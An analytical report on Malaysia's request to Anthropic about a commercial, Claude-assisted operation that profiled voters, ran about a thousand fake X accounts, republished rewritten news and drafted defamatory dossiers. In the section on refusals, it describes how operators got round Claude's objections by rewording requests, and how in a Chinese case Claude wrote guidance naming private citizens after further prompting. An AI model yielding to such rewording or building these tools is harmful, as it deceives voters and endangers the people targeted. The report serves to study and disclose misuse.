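# Malaysia's request to Anthropic over an alleged AI-run voter manipulation operation

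## The request, the parties and what came before

Malaysia's communications regulator has asked Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, for more information about an operation aimed at Malaysian voters. Anthropic made the operation public on 10 September 2026 in its misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Anthropic, a commercial service built with its AI model Claude profiled voters, ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and published fabricated news. Ministers told Parliament about the request in November. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reported that on 23 November the government still had no answer and the investigation had not moved. No reply had become public by early December.

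### Who is asking, and whom

Anthropic sells access to Claude, a family of AI models that write text and software. Customers can chat with Claude, build their own products on it, or use Claude Code, a tool for writing and running programs. Anthropic supplied the tool, discovered the abuse and is so far almost the only source of information about it. The company banned the account involved and presumably has whatever records it left, so the Malaysian side has to ask Anthropic for information.

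The request came from the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the national regulator of telephone networks, broadcasters and online services. Anthropic says that the people behind the platform, its term for the system aimed at Malaysia, pursued a contract with the country's national communications regulator. Anthropic also says it found no evidence that they succeeded. The next day, the MCMC said in a statement quoted by Haizan (2026) in *Laporan Anthropic* that it had no part in any such activity or dealings and that the matters described lay outside its mandate.

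The MCMC comes under the Communications Ministry, whose minister is Fahmi Fadzil and whose deputy minister is Teo Nie Ching. Fahmi said in early November that the commission wanted information and clarification from Anthropic, according to The Star's *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi* (2026). Two weeks later Parliament heard about an alleged operation that The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) describes as "foreign-linked". That description fits the alleged seller, whom Anthropic places in Istanbul, but nothing Anthropic has published rules out a Malaysian client.

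Most of what the public knows about the request comes from the Dewan Rakyat, the elected lower house of Parliament. Teo made the 23 November statement during the debate on the 2027 budget, when an opposition member, Wan Saiful Wan Jan, pressed for an update.

### Malaysian politics before the 16th general election

The Dewan Rakyat has 222 members, one for each constituency. The candidate with the most votes takes the seat, and a government needs 112 seats for a majority. No coalition won that many in the November 2022 election. The King then appointed Anwar Ibrahim, who leads the reformist coalition Pakatan Harapan, as prime minister. Anwar governs with parties from the Borneo states of Sabah and Sarawak and with an old rival, Barisan Nasional, the coalition that dominated Malaysian politics until its defeat in 2018. The main opposition is Perikatan Nasional, Wan Saiful's coalition, which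 gets most of its support from Malay Muslim voters.

Barisan Nasional is part of the government but has spoken publicly about the case. According to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026), its communications director, Neow Choo Seong, called the operation "a direct threat to Malaysia's electoral integrity" on 11 September and asked why a private company had found it before the authorities did. The government faces questions from its own side as well as from the opposition, and the September report gives both some reason to ask. Anthropic observed a request, made in support of Prime Minister Anwar, for a million artificial views on his account, and says the operators fabricated allegations against an opposition politician. Neither finding shows that Anwar or anyone in the government knew of the platform.

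On 25 November, Anwar said that Malaysia's 16th general election must take place before February 2028 and would probably fall around National Day (31 August) in 2027, according to Malaysiakini's *GE16 likely before or after National Day 2027, says PM* (2026). Under the constitution, a Parliament lasts five years from its first sitting, and a general election must be held within 60 days of dissolution. The current Parliament first sat in December 2022, which puts the deadline in February 2028.

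The date of the next general election was already in dispute when Anthropic published. At the start of September, the deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, said an early election would be "better", and CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar open to considering early GE* (2026) described Anwar as willing to consider one. Anthony Loke, whose Democratic Action Party belongs to Anwar's coalition, saw no need for one while the prime minister had a majority, and said in Malaysiakini's *Loke* (2026) that 15 months remained for reforms. The Star's *Melaka state assembly dissolved to pave way for 16th state polls* (2026) reported that the assembly was dissolved in late September, which opened the way to a state election.

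The platform's purpose can't be inferred from this calendar. Anthropic says that several of the operations it found coincided with national elections, but its examples are Moldova and Kenya. The fake news site in the Malaysian case got its web address on 10 May 2026, more than a year before the likely polling day.

### Race, religion and royalty

Malaysians call race, religion and royalty "the 3Rs". Anthropic calls them the country's most sensitive political and social faultlines and says the platform targeted them across all 222 constituencies.

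The constitution ties race, religion and royalty together. It protects a "special position" for Malays and for the indigenous peoples of Sabah and Sarawak, who together make up about 70 per cent of citizens, and governments have used it to build a system of preferences in public jobs, university places and business. Most other citizens are of Chinese or Indian descent. The constitution also defines a Malay as, among other things, a person who professes Islam, so an argument about religion quickly becomes one about race. Nine hereditary rulers head Islam in their own states and elect one of their number as King every five years, and the King must safeguard the special position. People can therefore easily take an attack on any one of the three as an attack on the other two.

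On 13 May 1969, days after a general election, riots broke out between Malays and Chinese in Kuala Lumpur. The official death toll was 196, but many historians think the real number was higher. Parliament afterwards made it seditious to question the special position or the rulers' sovereignty. Posts invoking 13 May still circulated on TikTok in November 2022, while the parties were bargaining over who would govern, and the company said it was on high alert.

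This helps explain why anyone would want a profile of each constituency. The ethnic and religious mix varies widely between seats, and a message that wins votes in a rural Malay seat may lose them in a Chinese-majority city seat. An operator with census and electoral data can pick a different grievance for each seat. Prime Minister Anwar has complained of something similar done by ordinary means. In the 25 November broadcast, he said social media made it easy for people to pose as experts and offer religious interpretations for political ends, Malaysiakini reported.

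### Influence for hire

An influence operation is an effort to shape public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic gives the example of a hundred social media accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens and all push the same political view for a week. These are fake accounts, meaning that an operator runs each one while posing as an invented person. Even if every post were accurate, or at least a defensible opinion, this would still be an influence operation, because the accounts deceive readers about who is speaking.

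In influence-as-a-service, a private firm sells operations of this kind to clients. According to Anthropic, this appeals to clients because they can rent a system they could never build themselves, and can plausibly deny involvement if it comes to light.

The second point makes an investigator's work harder. When a state propaganda office runs an operation, an investigator can usually infer something about the sponsor from the slant of the material, but a firm writes for whoever pays it. In another case in the September report, Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news sites, with matching X accounts and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences. Anthropic suspected from the content that one or more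 customers had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it could not confirm who had commissioned any of the work.

Attributing an operation means establishing who ran it, who owned it and who paid for it, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the Malaysian case, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic links the platform to an Istanbul technology company, which says it neither took part in the operation nor knew about it. Anthropic has not named a client.

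### What Anthropic forbids and why it publishes

Anthropic's usage policy sets the terms on which customers may use Claude. Earlier versions barred nearly all campaigning and lobbying. A revision that took effect in September 2025 allowed ordinary political writing and research, but still banned using Claude to target or deceive voters or to disrupt democratic processes. According to Anthropic, the platform broke these rules in several ways. Profiling voters by constituency to influence them would have violated the policy even if every message sent to them had been true.

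These are a company's terms of service, though, and breaching them is not by itself an offence in Malaysia. Anthropic can refuse a request, close an account and improve its detection, but it cannot question a suspect or fine anyone.

Anthropic can also publish what it finds. Social media companies began describing the networks they removed in the late 2010s, and AI developers did the same once people started using their models for such work. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It also hopes to help other developers recognise the same patterns on their own systems, and to give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. It publishes indicators, which are technical traces such as domains, addresses and account names that let others recognise an operation. It also labels each group of actors. The platform aimed at Malaysia is GTG-84005,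 where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group".

Anthropic had issued earlier reports in March, August and November 2025. The September 2026 edition covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in fields from cyber attacks to conventional weapons, and nine of its cases are influence operations. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, so they are a poor guide to how common such operations are. It says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which does not commit it to sharing with any particular government. Anthropic also decides what to leave out of the report, and companies do not normally publish the details an investigator would most want, such as the name on the account, the payment records and the full conversations with Claude.

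### Two earlier cases

Paid or organised political posting existed in Malaysia well before AI chatbots. Malaysians have long called the people who do it "cybertroopers", and parties on every side have accused one another of employing them.

The best-documented case is one that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported in August 2022. In its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* for the second quarter of that year, Meta said it had removed 596 Facebook accounts, 180 pages, 11 groups and 72 Instagram accounts that worked together under false identities to target Malaysians. The network posted memes in Malay supporting the government at the time and accused its critics of corruption. Some of its pages posed as independent news outlets while praising the police. Meta said its investigation had found links between the network and the Royal Malaysia Police.

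Anwar led the opposition at the time, so that network worked for his opponents. The case is relevant here mainly because the accounts were on Meta's own services, so Meta could see them and count their audience. About 427,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages. Anthropic does not have that kind of access to X. The 2022 case also makes it harder to assume that an operation aimed at Malaysians must have a foreign sponsor.

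Later episodes are less well documented. In a November 2026 report on the stalled investigation, Morden mentioned previous reports of coordinated efforts to artificially amplify political support in Malaysia. Morden also noted that the lack of progress raised doubts about whether the authorities could identify who was behind such operations.

The other precedent is the closest in method, though it is unrelated to Malaysia. Anthropic's first threat report, in the spring of 2025, described a commercial operator that used Claude to run more than a hundred invented personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided whether each should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. The personas served at least four separate campaigns, which favoured different political interests in Europe, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya. They exchanged posts with tens of thousands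 of real accounts, though none of their material went viral. Anthropic judged that the operator was selling to several clients, but named neither the operator nor the clients. It did name a company in the case of the platform aimed at Malaysia.

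## How the platform used Claude, up to August 2026

Anthropic traced the platform to a single Claude account, which it closed. The people using that account presented their product as defensive tools for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. In their own documentation, which Anthropic quotes, they advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform had four main parts: a system for targeting voters, a network of fake accounts on X, a fake news site and a series of fabricated dossiers.

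Claude did two kinds of work on them. It wrote software, which the operators could keep and run for themselves, and it wrote or rewrote text, which they could publish. Going by Anthropic's brief description, the work divides roughly like this:

| Part | Software from Claude | Text from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Voter targeting | A system that profiles each constituency | None described |
| Fake X accounts | Programs that manage the accounts, and dashboards | None described |
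| Malaysia Pulse, the news site | Probably the program that fetches and processes articles | Rewritten articles |
| Dossiers | None described | Successive drafts |

Claude may have done more than this. Anthropic covers the case in well under a thousand words and has published neither the operators' prompts nor their code. It doesn't say which Claude model they used. The misuse described across the September report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models in only one case, unrelated to elections, so the platform did not depend on the best AI available in 2026.

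### The voter records

To cover all 222 constituencies, the targeting system used census and electoral data, which Anthropic describes as real, and millions of voter records.

Much of this information is public. Malaysia's statistics department publishes census results by constituency, and anyone can look up election results. An operator who combines them can estimate each constituency's ethnic and age makeup and see how close its last election was. Political parties in many countries do the same before every campaign.

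Voter records are more sensitive because they concern named people. Malaysia had about 21 million registered voters at the 2022 general election, so "millions" could mean a tenth of them or nearly all. Anthropic says the operators had ingested the data (loaded it into their system) but doesn't say where they got it.

The platform's operators may not have needed to steal voters' data. The Star's *Claims of voters' data leak untrue, says Hamzah* (2022) reports that Hamzah Zainudin, then home minister, denied a leak in November 2022 and argued that the Election Commission releases only information such as names and identity card numbers. But a Malaysian identity card number contains the holder's date of birth and a code for the place of birth, and its last digit shows the holder's sex. A name often indicates ethnic background and, for Malays, religion. Parties also hold copies of the electoral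 roll for campaigning, so a client could have handed one over.

The other possibility is leaked data. Also in November 2022, someone alleged that the details of more than 800,000 voters had leaked from the Election Commission's MySPR website. The commission called this an old allegation that had resurfaced, and said it was investigating with the national cyber security agency, according to New Straits Times' *EC and Nacsa investigate alleged leak of personal data from MySPR website* (2022). A month later, SoyaCincau's *Database of 13 million Malaysians allegedly obtained from Maybank, Astro and SPR* (2022) described an online sale of records that had allegedly come from a bank, a pay-television company and the Election Commission. It also mentioned an earlier sale of 22.5 million people's records, which the government denied had come from the National Registration Department. Such data keeps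 circulating. In The Sun's *Data leak claims refer to old breach, says MKN*, the National Security Council said that personal data then spreading on social media probably came from intrusions before 2022.

No public evidence connects the platform with any of these leaks. The age of its records would help identify their source. In December 2021 Malaysia lowered the voting age to 18 and began registering voters automatically, and the roll grew from about 15 million names at the 2018 election to 21 million in 2022. A copy from before the change would lack most of the voters the change added. If the platform's records include them, the operators had either a newer roll or a different source.

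Anthropic says the operators used all this data to target race, religion and royalty. It doesn't say they sorted individual voters by these categories, and it is hard to see how they could have done so for royalty. The census counts people by ethnic group and religion, but no public dataset records what each voter thinks of the rulers, so royalty makes more sense as a subject for messages than as a way to sort voters.

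News reports differ on what Claude received. Koh (2026) wrote in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds* that the operators fed the census and electoral data into Claude. CNA reported in *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) that they used Claude to build the targeting system, which is closer to Anthropic's own wording. The difference matters for Malaysian investigators because, if voter records passed through Claude in bulk, Anthropic may still hold some of them and could say what they contained. If Claude only wrote the program that read them, Anthropic may have seen no more than a few sample rows.

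### The fake accounts and their dashboards

The platform had about a thousand fake accounts on X, roughly three times as many as any other influence operation for which the September report gives a count. Anthropic says the software gave each account a period of ordinary-looking activity before the operators used it, and took other steps to get past X's checks.

The operators used Claude Code to build dashboards for running the network. The dashboards tracked the likes and views that the fake accounts produced for each "target", which seems to mean an account the operators wanted to promote. Users could also set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic cannot verify the totals the dashboards recorded.

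Inflating a view count requires no writing. It is meant to make a post look popular to people who see the number, and perhaps also to influence the software that decides what X shows them. In the commercial operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025, by contrast, Claude wrote the personas' comments. Anthropic shows examples of the Malaysian fake accounts reposting and sharing the platform's material, but doesn't say who wrote their comments. It says the operators used Claude to "engineer and run" the network, but doesn't explain what running it involved.

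A thousand accounts is also a small number for a campaign in 222 constituencies. An even split would put four or five in each constituency, too few to pass for local opinion anywhere. More likely, they formed one pool that the operators could use to promote whatever they wanted that week.

### Malaysia Pulse

The news site, Malaysia Pulse, copied articles from genuine Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them several times, and published the results under invented bylines. It also took articles from TV BRICS, Xinhua, Sputnik/RIA and CGTN, which Anthropic describes as Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets. The operators removed the references to these sources and passed the articles off as independent Malaysian reporting.

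Anthropic doesn't say why the operators wanted several rewrites, but presumably each one made it harder for the original newspaper to recognise its own story. Anthropic reports a political slant in the French network's versions but not in these. It calls the site's material fake news but gives no example of an invented story and no count of articles. The deception it documents is about who wrote the articles and where they came from.

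Ordinary news would still have been useful to the operators. A steady supply of real stories makes a new site look established, and a paying client's material could appear among them without standing out. A new site that carried only political attacks would convince few readers. This is a guess about motive, but it would explain why anyone selling election manipulation would republish Xinhua.

Fake local news sites had used a Malaysian identity before. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, examined how involved a company called Shanghai Haixun was in five sites that posed as independent outlets from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Turkey, including one called Malay Daily. Using AI to repackage state media wasn't new either. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, found 11 web domains and 16 social media accounts or pages that almost certainly used AI tools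 to translate and summarise stories from CGTN.

Graphika judged from technical traces left by the domains and accounts that the people behind those sites were very likely in China. Copying CGTN would have been weak evidence by itself, because anyone can do it. Malaysia Pulse's use of articles from both Russian and Chinese outlets is likewise weak evidence that either government was involved in the operation, and Anthropic doesn't report that either was. The site may have used the articles simply as free filler.

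### The dossiers

The operators also produced dossiers, styled as intelligence reports, that made allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. In its written account, Anthropic doesn't name the targets or say whether anyone outside the operation received a dossier. This gap matters because a dossier can do harm if it reaches even one newspaper editor or police officer who believes it.

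Anthropic states flatly in one place that the operators made up the allegations, but in another it says only that Claude could find no corroboration in its own research. The second statement is much weaker, because an AI model may also fail to find evidence for a true allegation. Anthropic may have better evidence that the allegations are false, such as conversations in which the operators invented them, but it has published none.

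Anthropic said Claude was used to "iterate" the dossiers, which suggests that it produced successive drafts from material the operators supplied. This is the only one of the four parts in which Claude is known to have recognised what it was working on.

### An illustrative example

The following example is invented. It connects the parts in the order Anthropic's description implies, but Anthropic has not published a case of one item going through all of them.

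For example, a constituency might have 80,000 registered voters, 55 per cent of them Malay, 35 per cent Chinese and 10 per cent Indian. At the last election 60,000 people voted, nearly all for one of two candidates, and the winner's majority was 1,900. If 951 of the winner's voters, about 1.6 per cent of everyone who voted, had switched sides, the other candidate would have won, so the targeting system marks the seat as worth attention. The seat's profile also includes a local quarrel over land for places of worship.

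A real newspaper then reports that the local council has postponed a decision about a plot of land that both a mosque committee and a Chinese school have asked for. The platform copies the article and has Claude rewrite it. The rewrite keeps the facts, but its headline is about the mosque's long wait, and it mentions the school only in the last paragraph. Malaysia Pulse publishes this version under the name of a reporter who doesn't exist. Some of the fake accounts share it, an operator sets the number of artificial views, and the dashboard records the progress. A voter who comes across the post sees what looks like a widely read local news story.

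Anthropic documents the copying, the rewriting, the false byline, the sharing by fake accounts and the setting for views. It doesn't document the slanted headline or the use of a constituency profile to choose the story. An ordinary post on X is visible to people all over the country, so knowing a constituency well doesn't help an operator reach the voters in it. The operators would have needed some other way to deliver messages locally, perhaps advertisements or messaging groups, and Anthropic describes none. The constituency profiles may have been more useful for impressing clients than for targeting messages.

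### What Claude refused

Claude refused, or partly refused, the operators' requests at several points. In one of the two cases Anthropic describes, Claude had identified a dossier as material for political defamation. In the other, it balked at language that openly suggested a psychological operation. In response, the operators negotiated what Anthropic calls "sanitized wording" and kept building toward the same capability. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests Claude refused, or whether Claude ever finished the document it had objected to.

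Claude's objection to the language of psychological operations is easier to get round than its objection to defamation. A user can drop the language and still ask for the same program, whereas a defamatory document would do the same harm however politely the user asked for it. It was still reasonable for Claude to react to the words, since they are often the only evidence of a user's purpose that a model gets, but the user also learns from each refusal which words to avoid.

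Other operators in the September report did much the same. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to score the work of a radio station's staff, partly on political grounds. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a programme to suppress unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as people to "control". Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in that group of cases. But Claude also declined to help another Chinese operation with covert interrogation, and Anthropic doesn't report that the users found a way round the refusal.

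Many of the requests behind a platform like this would seem harmless even without rewording. Someone might ask Claude for census figures by constituency, then for a list of the closest seats. They might ask it to rewrite a news article in a different style, and later to build a page that displays views and likes. Parties, newsrooms and advertising agencies ask for such things every day, and a model that refused them all would be of little use. The harm comes from combining the results, and a model that handles one request at a time may never have enough context to refuse. The operators' cover story would also have helped them, because a firm that claims to fight disinformation has an innocent reason to be interested in fake accounts.

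This explanation doesn't cover every request, though. A program that makes invented people look real before an operator deploys them has few honest uses, and so does a control for the number of artificial views. Those requests should have looked suspicious even in isolation. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude objected to them. If Claude built both tools without complaint, the safeguards missed something fairly obvious, and the difficulty of judging harmless-looking fragments is a poor excuse. If it objected and then accepted a new description, the failure was the same as with the softened wording elsewhere.

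A company can review everything an account has done over weeks, and a string of refusals followed by rewordings is a warning sign. Anthropic says its internal detections found this account but doesn't say whether the refusals played any part.

The Malaysian case shows that a refusal could only delay a determined paying customer. But these cases don't show that refusals rarely work, because a customer who gave up after the first refusal would have built nothing worth reporting.

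### When the platform was active

Malaysia Pulse's web domain dates from 10 May 2026, the only exact public date for the operation itself. A YouTube channel that Anthropic links to the operation posted its only video a few weeks later.

Anthropic does not say when the operation started or when the account was closed. Claude was rewriting articles for Malaysia Pulse, so the account was probably still open after the site got its domain. The September report covers nothing later than August, so Anthropic probably closed the account between mid-May and the end of August.

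It is harder to tell when the project began. The domain could mark its start or a late addition to it. An earlier start is plausible because the operators had to prepare a thousand accounts before using them. The accounts could help narrow down the date, since X shows the month in which each user joined and Anthropic lists fake accounts among its indicators for the case. Anthropic said that most of the French network's fake accounts dated from June and July 2025, but it gives no similar information for the Malaysian ones.

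The end date is also unclear. Closing the account cut the operators off from Claude, which would have stopped the rewriting unless they moved to another company's model, but it would not have erased the software they already had. Anthropic's indicators also include code repositories, where programmers store their work online, and the company doesn't say whether anyone has taken them down.

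## How Anthropic found the platform and how far it reached voters

Anthropic says it found the Claude account behind the platform through its internal detections and removed the account. It doesn't say what triggered the detections or credit anyone outside the company, although it says each of its case studies explains who else contributed. In the Central African case, Anthropic acted on a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project whose reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI passed on a tip about suspected repeat offenders on its own service. The Malaysian case has no similar outside source, and Anthropic was badly placed to measure the platform's reach.

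### What an AI company can see

A social media company usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but an AI company may see it earlier because the operators ask its model to help plan the campaign, choose targets and write the material. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic could presumably see the code for the targeting system and the dashboards, drafts of the dossiers, and news articles before and after Claude rewrote them. It could also see which of the operators' requests went unfulfilled.

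This evidence shows what the operators were trying to build much better than it shows what happened next. Anthropic says it loses visibility once an operation is live and then relies on public sources, data from other companies and news reports. It can't tell how many people opened an article on Malaysia Pulse, or whether a view on X came from a person or a program. X should have login records and IP addresses for the fake accounts, and the website's host may have its traffic logs, but none of these records are public.

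The operators built their dashboards with Claude Code, so Anthropic did see some figures for posts that were already live, but those figures came from the operators' own software.

Seeing an operation early also doesn't guarantee stopping it early. Anthropic says it cut off the French advertising agency's network before the network built a genuine audience. It doesn't say this about the Malaysian platform, which seems to have already had fake accounts, a news site and a YouTube channel when Anthropic acted.

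Banning accounts does little to stop people who can open new ones. The operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects the operator to try again. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic says it used what it recovered to map the whole operation and disrupt future misuse, but it doesn't say whether the operators have tried to return.

### The indicators and who has checked them

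For the Malaysian platform, Anthropic lists web domains that the operators controlled, the internet addresses of their servers, code repositories, fake accounts and the fake news channel. Outsiders can use each of these to start their own investigation. Domain records show when someone registered a site. A server address can lead to other sites on the same machine, and shared hosting helped Anthropic connect about 70 French sites to a single operator. A code repository, if still public, may show who changed the code and when. Anyone can look up a fake account's followers and posts while X leaves the account up.

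When X suspends an account, its posts disappear from public view. Removing a network quickly is good for voters, but it leaves outside investigators who haven't saved the posts with much less evidence of what the network did.

By early December, neither X nor YouTube was known to have announced anything about the Malaysian accounts or channel. Anthropic doesn't mention alerting either company in the Malaysian case study, but it probably did, because in its account of the Bangladeshi network it says it shared indicators with the relevant platforms, "as in the other operations described here".

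Google, which owns YouTube, publishes a quarterly list of the coordinated campaigns it has removed. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) includes a removal of just two blogs, so a single channel wouldn't be too small to list. But that edition stops at 30 June, more than two months before Anthropic published its findings, so any removal after that publication would belong in a later edition.

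X rarely announces such removals, so its silence is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who used to analyse these networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes a recent announcement by X as its first public takedown in years. X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Nearly three months earlier, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had described what looks like some of the same network. If X took as long in the Malaysian case, it would announce a removal around 10 December. X may also have suspended the accounts without telling anyone.

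Outside checks used to be more common. Twitter, as X was then called, gave researchers data on networks it had removed, and DiResta counts more than 70 analyses of such operations by the Stanford group between 2019 and 2024. Some found that an alarming network had almost no audience. In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter released data on six networks aimed at the US midterm elections. They had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 per cent, got no likes. DiResta's maxim is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The Stanford group has since closed, which DiResta blames on political pressure. DiResta has an obvious stake in that argument, but the figures are still a good reason not to judge a network by its size.

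No outside analysis of the Malaysian accounts or of Malaysia Pulse has appeared, from the Malaysian regulator or anyone else.

Even a statement from X might not settle much. In a 2025 dispute with no known connection to the platform Anthropic found, Malaysiakini alleged that hundreds of accounts were acting together around Anwar's Facebook page. Meta said it had found no abnormal activity, and Teo, the deputy communications minister, told Parliament that "we should accept this fact", according to Malay Mail (2025). Malaysiakini stood by its story. Meta could see far more than the reporters, but it was defending its own service, and outsiders had little way to check its answer.

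### What a Category Two rating means

Anthropic rates the Malaysian operation as Category Two on the six-category Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at Graphika, published the scale in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. He wrote in *The Breakout Scale* that he wanted a way to compare operations as soon as investigators found them, using evidence that others could check. Analysts can apply the scale without measuring whether anyone changed their behaviour, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains.

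| Category | How far the operation got | Cases Anthropic put there |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenya |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Malaysia; the French agency's network; an Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Bangladesh; Iranian state-aligned bodies; a network directed from the United Arab Emirates |
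| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplified it | None |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | None |

The Malaysian operators had material on X, YouTube and their own website, which rules out Category One. Anthropic kept the rating at Category Two because it found no evidence that the material had spread into "authentic communities", where real Malaysians, and not only the operators' own accounts, would be sharing it.

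Publishing more does not move an operation up the scale. The Kenyan operator used Claude to produce batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous, which Anthropic says stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. The French agency's network published much more, but it also got no further than its own sites and accounts.

The Central African operation had wider reach because it had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group created and funded in 2017. Operators used Claude to prepare material that the station broadcast daily on FM and that local news outlets also carried. Across its nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. No established outlet of this kind has been reported for the Malaysian platform, which had a website a few months old and a YouTube channel with one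 video.

The difference between Categories Two and Three is harder to defend. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi network in Category Three because videos matching its output appeared on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels, but it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience beyond those accounts. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms. On a strict reading, the Bangladeshi network might belong in Category Two with the Malaysian one, so it would be unwise to conclude from the ratings that the Bangladeshi network reached more voters.

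*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but is harder to apply to those that don't. It quotes Anthropic saying in April 2025 that investigators needed new frameworks for operations built on relationships. In one such operation, described in the September report, an Iranian opposition network had an AI agent impersonate a real activist and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This impersonation could seriously harm a few dozen people, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

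The rating mainly describes how far Malaysia Pulse and the fake accounts' own posts spread. The scale fits two other parts of the Malaysian platform poorly. A fabricated dossier can do damage without spreading at all, and when artificial views are added to a politician's posts, those posts already have a real audience, so there is no breakout to measure.

### Millions of views that nobody has verified

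One of the dashboards recorded figures "in the millions" for the account of a senior Malaysian government official, whom Anthropic doesn't name. Anthropic separately mentions the request for a million artificial views on Prime Minister Anwar's account. It doesn't say whether these are the same account, or whether the operators delivered the million views.

Anthropic says it can't verify the recorded figures because the operators' own tools produced them. The dashboard might have counted every view the software tried to create, including those X rejected. It might also have copied the public total on each post, which would include views from genuine readers, and a senior official's posts can attract many of them. The operators were selling the system, so they had a reason to show a client large numbers.

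If a thousand accounts each open a post once, they add at most a thousand views. For those accounts to produce a million views, each has to generate a thousand, for example by opening 100 posts ten times each. Software can do that easily, but only X could say whether it would count all those views.

Fake engagement does get through, though. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested this for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga. Between September and November 2025 they bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 non-political posts they had made for the test on seven platforms. They identified 30,011 fake accounts behind the engagement. Five weeks after the purchase, X had removed 82 per cent of the fake accounts identified there, far more than Instagram or TikTok. But 43 per cent of the fake engagement on X was still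 visible after four weeks.

If X had done equally well against the Malaysian network, about 180 of the thousand accounts would have remained after five weeks. The operators' accounts may have lasted longer, because the software gave them a normal-looking history and regularly changed their internet addresses. The Riga experiment makes it plausible that the dashboards recorded some real activity on X, but it doesn't show whether the total was in the thousands or the millions.

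Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also checked the price of fake accounts. On X the average was a little over one euro cent, so a thousand basic accounts would cost about €13. The Malaysian operators' accounts were probably worth more because of the preparation that went into them. Still, a thousand accounts is not many in this market, and the number is weak evidence of the operators' budget.

As Anthropic describes them, the dashboards tracked likes and views but not whether the inflated numbers brought a post any real readers, so even accurate dashboards would not show how far the operation reached voters.

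### A thousand accounts and 21 million voters

The average constituency had about 95,000 registered voters at the 2022 election. If the operators had spread their thousand accounts evenly, each constituency would have had about 4.5, or one for every 21,000 voters. The ratio of accounts to voters would probably be slightly lower now because the roll keeps growing. The Election Commission added 41,958 new voters in October 2026, according to Astro Awani's *Hampir 42,000 pemilih baharu didaftarkan pada Oktober, semakan dibuka hingga 21 Jan*.

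Operators could get more accounts per voter by concentrating on one state. Melaka, which was due to vote on 14 November, had nearly 700,000 voters, according to The Star's *Nearly 700k voters set to hit the polls on Nov 14* (2026). Using all thousand accounts there would have given the operators one for every 700 voters. Sarawak, which votes on 12 December, has more than two million voters, according to The Star's *State polls* (2026), so the same accounts would give them one for every 2,000 or more. Nothing public suggests that the operators had either election in mind.

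Anthropic's case study gives no follower totals for the Malaysian network. Without them, the number of accounts shows roughly how large the operation was but almost nothing about how many people saw it, because one account with 100,000 followers can reach more people than a thousand accounts with none.

It is easier to estimate how large an effect would have to be to change a result. Turnout in 2022 was about 74 per cent, so about 70,000 people voted in the average constituency. If an operation persuaded one in every thousand of them, or 70 people, to switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up, the winner's majority would fall by 140 votes. Very few seats are that close. An effect this small could change the result in one or two of them, but it would be hard to distinguish from chance.

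### Could an operation like this change votes?

To show that an operation changed votes, researchers would have to compare what people did with what they would probably have done without it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that this is the only rigorous way to assess online influence, and that figures such as view counts are useful only as steps towards it. Nobody has published such a comparison for the Malaysian platform. The closest studies each tested something similar to one part of the platform.

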